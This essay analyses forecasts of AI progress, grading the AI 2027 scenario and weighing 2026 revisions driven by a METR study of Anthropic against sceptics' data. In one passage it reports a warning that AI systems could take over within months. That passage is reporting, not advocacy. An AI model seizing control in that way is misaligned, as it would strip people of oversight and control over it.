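A survey's overall forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If three people put the chance of a milestone by 2035 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the median is 10%.

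*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff know more about what AI can do, but they also chose to work at an AI company and see AI perform the kind of work it does best. A Nobel-level discovery would be a much smaller achievement than superintelligence.

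### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated predictions for people to score its work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known forecast, is a scenario with full coding automation at the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year, which is different from a median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and all later years together 45%, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so the median is 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication.

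*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events. It measured the pace of each quantity as a percentage of the predicted pace. Overall, progress had run at about 65%. Scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

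Some grades depend on how one reads the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. Averaging the individual predictions gave an overall grade of 75%, while averaging by category gave a lower figure, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred. They revised the overall grade to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

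Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace gives new dates. The scenario came out in April 2025, with full coding automation 21 months away and superintelligence about 33 months away.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

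This assumes that if the scenario was right about 2025, it will be right about 2027. The early predictions were mostly about benchmarks, money and chips, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development. A good score on the early predictions therefore gives only limited support to the later ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, and after allowing for this they put the takeoff at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

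### How the forecasts moved during 2026

AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder was then late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, and in August to November 2027.

Part of the April change came from new measurements of time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder would require. He and his colleagues had put it at three years, but he changed his figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, this judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

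By August the team had started to rely more on coding uplift. Their simplest calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way:

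| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | late 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The calculation also gives predictions people can check sooner. With the original inputs, coding uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. If a careful trial in June found an uplift of only 2, the forecast date would need to move later.

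Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But the methods are not fully independent, because each one estimates how much effective compute Automated Coder needs, and the same model then predicts when developers will have that much. An error in the model's compute forecast would shift all three dates together.

### The November update

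On 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. They now expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They cited METR's study as the biggest reason, inferring from it that AI had raised the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level.

They used several methods to get from there to SAR.

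| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | A steady rise in how much each point adds | July or December 2027 |
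| Davidson's toy model | AI research can keep accelerating through software alone | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

Much of the table relies on information from one company, Anthropic, so the agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The uplift figures are its staff's estimates of their own speed, and the automation levels come from its own chart. METR worked from Anthropic's records, and the case for 1.7 rests mostly on the METR team's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If Anthropic's scores exaggerate the change, or if its staff overrate their tools, the dates in several rows would all move later. Davidson's toy model adds little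 support for the feedback loop, because it assumes the loop is strong enough.

The February 2027 date is also weak because it rests on a small and unusual group of simulated histories. The new calculation discards every history that doesn't match the 1.7 times speed-up from AI in November, and in August even the project's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of reaching that by then at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been so wrong but came to no strong conclusion. When they also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

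A surprise of that size could mean that the model was wrong or that the 1.7 is too high. A 4% chance means odds of 24 to 1 against such an acceleration. To make it as likely as not, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as probable if the acceleration was real as if it wasn't. The evidence is unlikely to be that strong, since METR's team would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. The old model can't be fully trusted either, because it had never been tested in this way, but the filtered result treats an uncertain estimate as an observation.

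Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, but when they graded the scenario in August, they thought overall progress was at 70–90% of its pace. Both can be true, because research could accelerate late in 2026 before the effects show up in other measures. If it did, progress on the scenario's other predictions should start catching up during the first half of 2027.

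### Other forecasts from late 2026

Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual rise, told Patel in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. He was warning about a possibility, so the 6 to 12 months can't be compared directly with a median date. His warning is consistent with his earlier view, since a gradual rise can still be very fast.

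Patel expects AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though it is closer to TED-AI than to Bostrom's definition. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of the results in mathematics, which don't depend on Anthropic's staff surveys. He also cites METR's study and the companies' own figures on AI use.

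Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks much of the November movement was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was going.

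*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, has the broadest group of well-known authors. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern neural-network research. They argue that thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Better AI could then enlarge that workforce further and compress years of progress into months or less.

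The summary gives no date of its own, only the view of some experts that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the paper describes an explosion as far from certain. Limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. So the paper is good evidence that leading scientists take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't support the claim that they expect SAR in 2027.

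### The sceptics

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied progress towards automated AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research may be automated soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, from gathering data in other fields, and METR's findings give them no reason to expect a shorter one. This objection seems right, so the 35–65% for TED-AI depends on much more than the study that prompted it.

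He also tests the reported uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep it. In the formula he uses, making researchers seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many of them. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

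The comparison is useful but imperfect, because it comes from a different company and its baseline was an older AI model. That model already helped, so the uplift compared with no AI must be larger than 1.3. But it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 and its predecessors accounted for most of a sevenfold gain.

Tadepalli's other new evidence is that Google DeepMind has rejoined the leading labs with its Gemini 4 models. DeepMind's research automation results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If automation already determined which lab led, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind.

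Naam bases the argument on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the 80% time horizons that people infer from index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. Those on the *AI 2027* curve are more than 110 times as long as either company's. Differences in whose working time the companies measured may explain much of these gaps, but because the data come from outside Anthropic, they are a valuable check on forecasts that depend on Anthropic's data.

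### Scoring people who gave probabilities

The Brier score is a simple way to score a yes-or-no forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. AI has now done it, so 81% scores 0.04 and 30% scores 0.49. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86.

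Whether TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 is a single question, so the outcome won't reveal much about whose forecasting method is better. If it hasn't arrived by then, a forecast of 35% will score 0.12 and one of 65% will score 0.42. If it has, the scores will be reversed. To compare methods, forecasters need many smaller predictions that come due earlier.

Todd compared several kinds of forecaster over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended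 to take between six and eighteen months.

Superforecasters fared better in an older comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. But the tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the overall result could hide a difference in accuracy on the AI questions.

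Todd's comparison doesn't show that the fastest forecast is always best, since most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Many of the capability forecasts also missed for the same reason, which is that forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd says he had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Adding a further correction because past forecasts were too slow would count the same misses twice.

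A good record of forecasting benchmarks may also be less useful from now on. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021. The technical predictions, including chatbots and then agents, held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Most of the 2027 forecasts depend on whether governments or companies slow AI down, which is a political question.

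### Forecasts that rest on the same evidence

Ten people who read the same report and all choose 2027 provide less evidence than ten people who reach that date independently. Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by two years. If the errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by about 0.6 years. If 80% of the variation in the errors comes from shared sources, the average is typically wrong by about 1.8 years, which is hardly better than a single forecast.

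Double counting can also make a reader far too confident. Suppose a reader gives SAR in 2027 a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and then decides that METR's findings are three times as likely if SAR is coming that year as if it isn't. The odds become even, or 50%. If the reader applies the same factor of three for each of two bloggers who changed their minds because of METR, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, without any new information.

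A remedy is to list the evidence first and attach the forecasts to it.

| Evidence | Who relies on it | Which way it points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's scores, staff reports and automation chart, with METR's reading of them | AI Futures Project, and partly Patel and GovAI | Sooner |
| AI's results in mathematics | Patel | Sooner |
| OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research | Naam and Tadepalli | Later |
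| Scores of earlier capability forecasts | Todd | Sooner than most forecasters had expected |

Each row should count once, however many people repeat it. A forecaster can add to shared evidence by finding an error or supplying a better model, as Tadepalli did with the chips used for experiments. Someone who only reports a new median after reading METR's work adds very little.

A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute offers a way to find out where people disagree. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how far progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). Two people who give the same answer to "what would follow if AI doubled the pace of research?" but different dates disagree about the present evidence. If their answers to that question differ, even a perfect measurement of how much AI speeds up research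 today won't resolve the disagreement. An equally detailed study inside OpenAI or Google could resolve much more of the disagreement about present evidence than another forecast based on Anthropic.
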